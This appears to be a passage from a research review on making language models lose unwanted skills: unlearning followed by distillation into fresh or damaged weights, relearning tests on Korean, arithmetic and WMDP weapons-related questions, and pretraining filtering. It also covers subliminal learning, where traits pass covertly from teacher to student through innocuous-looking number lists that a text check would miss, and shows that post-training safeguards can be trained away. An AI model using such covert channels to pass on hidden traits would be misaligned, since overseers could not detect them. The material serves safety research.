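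To measure how much knowledge of Korean remained, the researchers trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's original training. They repeated the test with ten learning rates and compared each model's fastest recovery. The formerly bilingual student relearned Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared in an experiment with 300-million-parameter models, where addition and subtraction were the skills to keep and multiplication and division were the skills to remove.

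The oracle is the baseline because it shows how fast a similar model learns Korean from nothing. However, the formerly bilingual student had trained for longer overall, which may have helped it learn any new language. A model first trained on English and Japanese, then matched to the oracle, would show how much of the advantage was specific to Korean.

Two networks can behave identically even though one would relearn a skill much faster. Suppose each network outputs a·b·x, where a and b are its weights, and the unwanted skill is to output 1 when x is 1. In both networks a is 0, so the output is always 0, but b is still 2 in the network that has unlearned the skill and 0.02 in the one that never had it. One step of retraining with a learning rate of 0.1 raises a by 0.1·b, which gives an output of 0.4 in the first network and 0.00004 in the second.

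Training the first network to keep outputting 0 would not remove the useful value of b, because the output is already correct and so the gradient is zero. Weight decay would shrink b, but with the settings Lee and colleagues used for the language experiment, it would have shrunk an otherwise unchanged weight by only a few per cent.

The two students had the same architecture, teacher and training data, so the difference between them came from the fresh weights. Developers usually distil a model to make it smaller, and a smaller student may also lose rare skills because it has less capacity. In this experiment, however, the student with fresh weights failed to learn Korean despite having as much capacity as its teacher.

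The experiment also shows that a model may still have a skill even if it behaves like a model without it. The cases in which quantisation restored unlearned knowledge support the same conclusion.

### Unlearning before distillation

A developer who had an oracle could use it directly, so Lee and colleagues tested whether an ordinary unlearned model could replace it as the teacher. They used three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the unwanted data and better on the wanted data. Maximum entropy trains it to give every token the same probability on unwanted text. The third method was RMU, which Shilov and colleagues compared with routing.

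Maximum entropy raised the bilingual model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45, so the teacher's outputs contained almost no information about Korean.

The researchers then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised network of the same design, using the original mixture of English and Korean. The student processed a lot of Korean text, but the loss compared its predictions only with the teacher's probabilities, never with the actual next token.

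With all three methods, on both language and arithmetic, the distilled student relearned the unwanted skill more slowly than its teacher did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems. The maximum entropy teacher solved 1.3% and 80%, respectively. Lee and colleagues attribute the RMU student's weaker resistance to its poorer teacher. That makes sense if the student learns from outputs alone, because it can then pick up any unwanted skill the teacher still shows and the teacher's new mistakes.

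Unlearning used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering would require a correct label for every example. But the student has to train from scratch for as many steps as the original model. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, pruning produced small specialist models from less data than distillation because it kept trained weights, but here the developer wants to discard those weights.

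### Starting from damaged weights

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ<sub>perturbed</sub> = (1 − α)θ<sub>suppressed</sub> + αβN.

Here θ<sub>suppressed</sub> contains the unlearned model's weights, and N contains random values like those that normally initialise a network. α controls how much of each old weight to replace, and β scales the random values. With α and β both at 1, the student starts from random weights. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 combined with a random value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212.

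Most of that change comes from shrinking the old weight, and the researchers found that shrinking alone, with β at 0, can also work. This is surprising because shrinking every weight by the same factor destroys no information, and dividing by 0.4 would restore the original weights. Shrinking presumably works because it damages all of the model's behaviour, so distillation has to repair the whole network, and the teacher's outputs guide the repair only towards what the teacher still does.

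The researchers distilled each damaged copy until it recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skill or had been trained on all the pretraining data once. They measured robustness on a scale where 0 is the unlearned model and 1 is the oracle. For example, if after relearning the unlearned model solved 80% of multiplication problems, the oracle 20% and the student 35%, the student's robustness would be (35 − 80)/(20 − 80), or 0.75. On language, robustness rose roughly in line with computation, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, but arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55.

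At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with a reported 60% to 80% of the computation. However, this figure counts training steps. The teacher must also process the text in each distillation step, which adds about a third to the computation if a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward pass. With steps of equal size, the method would use about 80% to 107% of the computation needed for retraining, so the saving in labels is more certain than the saving in computation. A developer who has not yet trained any model would also have to count the computation needed to train the teacher.

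### The test on dangerous knowledge

Korean is easy to separate from English, so Lee and colleagues also used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons. They tested Gemma-2-2B, a released Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on the biology and cybersecurity questions. They applied unlearning, shrank the weights with α at 0.25, and distilled. For each method, they reported the relearning set-up that recovered the most knowledge.

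Distillation slowed relearning for both subjects and both unlearning methods tested. But average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about 5%, and stronger damage hurt the model much more. Other methods balanced resistance to relearning with general knowledge about as well.

| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
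| 0.6 | 25 |

Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, which offers four answers to each question. An α of 0.6 had worked in the smaller models, but repairing them took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The same shares of Gemma's 2 trillion training tokens would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. With Gemma, the researchers used 300 million, or 0.015%, and did not have the original data.

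They attribute the weaker result to this shortage, and expect that a developer with the full data and enough computation would not have this problem. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The evidence that distillation can nearly erase a skill comes from models with 100 to 300 million parameters, while the Gemma result shows only that distillation slows relearning.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

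A student also seems able to learn things that its teacher's outputs don't visibly contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

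Cloud's group also proved a theorem that may help to explain this. As *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) summarises it, if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own loss.

A simplified version with squared error shows why. Suppose training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and let J contain the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights for some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One imitation step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

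Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative, whatever the input was. If Δ was itself a step that lowered the teacher's loss, the student's step cannot raise that loss, to a first approximation.

Suppose a teacher and a student both compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and start with both weights at 0.5. Training moves the teacher's weights to (0.7, 0.6), a change of (0.2, 0.1). On the unrelated input (1, −1), the teacher now outputs 0.1 and the student outputs 0. One imitation step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the student's weights by (0.05, −0.05). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product of the two changes is 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is positive, so the student moves in the teacher's direction overall.

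The theorem covers a single small step and does not establish how much of a trait the student acquires. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that imitation will keep transferring the trait as the student's weights change during training.

A capability can also transfer in this way. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, trained a student to imitate a digit classifier on pure noise, and it learned to classify digits if it shared the teacher's initial weights. When they varied the initial weights gradually, the student's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the similarity of its internal representations to the teacher's. They argue that shared initial weights give both networks the same way of turning hidden units into outputs, so when the student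 matches the teacher's outputs, its hidden units come to represent the same things. In two independently initialised networks, there is no reason for a particular unit to play the same part.

### Students that start elsewhere

Cloud's group found no transfer between independently initialised models, which suggested that a shared initialisation was necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this by training small open language models on lists of numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They counted a run as a success if the student gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did, where the controls had trained on numbers from models without the preference.

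| Teacher and student | Successful runs (%) | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | |
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | |
| Same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different training text | 37 | 2.1 |
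| Different initial weights, same training text | 48 | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37 | 2.5 |

Transfer was much weaker between different models but did not disappear. When both properties differed, chance would seldom produce a success rate above about 2% for the Pythia models. Sharing the original random weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. The theorem applies to models that start fine-tuning from the same weights, so it directly covers only the rows for the same model.

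Transfer between different models may have occurred partly because the numbers were somewhat related to the preference. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that kept only how often the teacher used each number. These preserved 40% to 92% of the same-model effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

The researchers also tested students that wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Sharing a model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage here. The text didn't mention animals, but the teacher could still give animal words higher probabilities. When they used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply. Almost none remained between a 160-million-parameter teacher and a 410-million-parameter student. Much of this transfer therefore went through the teacher's ordinary output probabilities,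 which a check of the text alone would miss.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared only when fine-tuning used small LoRA adapters, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, got transfer in Pythia-160M by training all its weights, so adapters are not necessary in every model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the prompt. One student's answer was "wolves" 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its fine-tuning and 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning.

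Repeated distillation may not remove a trait completely. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, each new student starts from the same base model and learns from the previous one. The probe score for the trait dropped sharply at the first step, then declined slowly over nine more generations. If that trend continued, the score would be 51% of the original teacher's at generation 30 and 45% at generation 100.

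These results qualify the case for fresh weights but do not overturn it. Transmitting the ability to predict Korean takes far more information than transmitting a preference for one animal. Lee and colleagues' randomly initialised students learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, so little of the skill can have passed to them from the teacher. A student that starts from a damaged copy of its teacher is less well protected, because imitation may pull it back towards the teacher's weights, including those that support the hidden skill. This may partly explain why a smaller α gave less resistance, although old weights that survived the damage would have the same effect. A cautious developer would also draw new random weights for the student instead of reusing the teacher's initial ones.

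### Leaving the material out of pretraining

Distillation is meant to imitate an oracle, which is a model trained on filtered data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their simplest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. A second version used a classifier to restore harmless documents in the last stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

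When the researchers scored each answer to the WMDP biology questions separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did better when they could see all the options together, but models can often guess the answer to such questions from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option is right 46% of the time on the original benchmark.

The relearning test ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, much longer than Lee and colleagues' test on Korean. The filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted material. It quickly lost its effect even when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Those articles are unlikely to have taught the missing facts, so this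 is good evidence that the models had kept them. The same training did not improve the filtered models' scores.

Filtering removed stored facts, but the filtered models still did well when given a passage that contained the answer. Similarly, heavily pruned models could still use a passage after they had begun to lose stored facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, because a tendency does not depend on a small set of documents.

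Lee and colleagues argue that filtering data precisely at the required scale is impractical. O'Brien and colleagues' filter weakens the objection about computation, because it used less than 1% of the computation for training, but it also discarded some harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* shows that precision still matters. It tested filters meant to keep medicine out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After whole documents were removed, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Removing individual medical tokens instead lowered that fraction to less than one seven-thousandth. Both methods worked better at larger sizes, because the ordinary models improved faster on medicine than the filtered ones did.

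Relearning showed a similar difference. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with an ordinary model as one that had unlearned medicine through RMU, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. A real filter can therefore fall well short of the perfect one that Lee and colleagues used as their standard. Distillation after unlearning might do better than a poor filter on a subject that is hard to separate, but the Gemma experiment had no filtered model for comparison.

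A linear probe on the filtered models could still tell medical tokens from others almost as well as one on an ordinary model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. It was much worse at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A model seems to need little training on a subject to recognise it, but more to draw distinctions within it.
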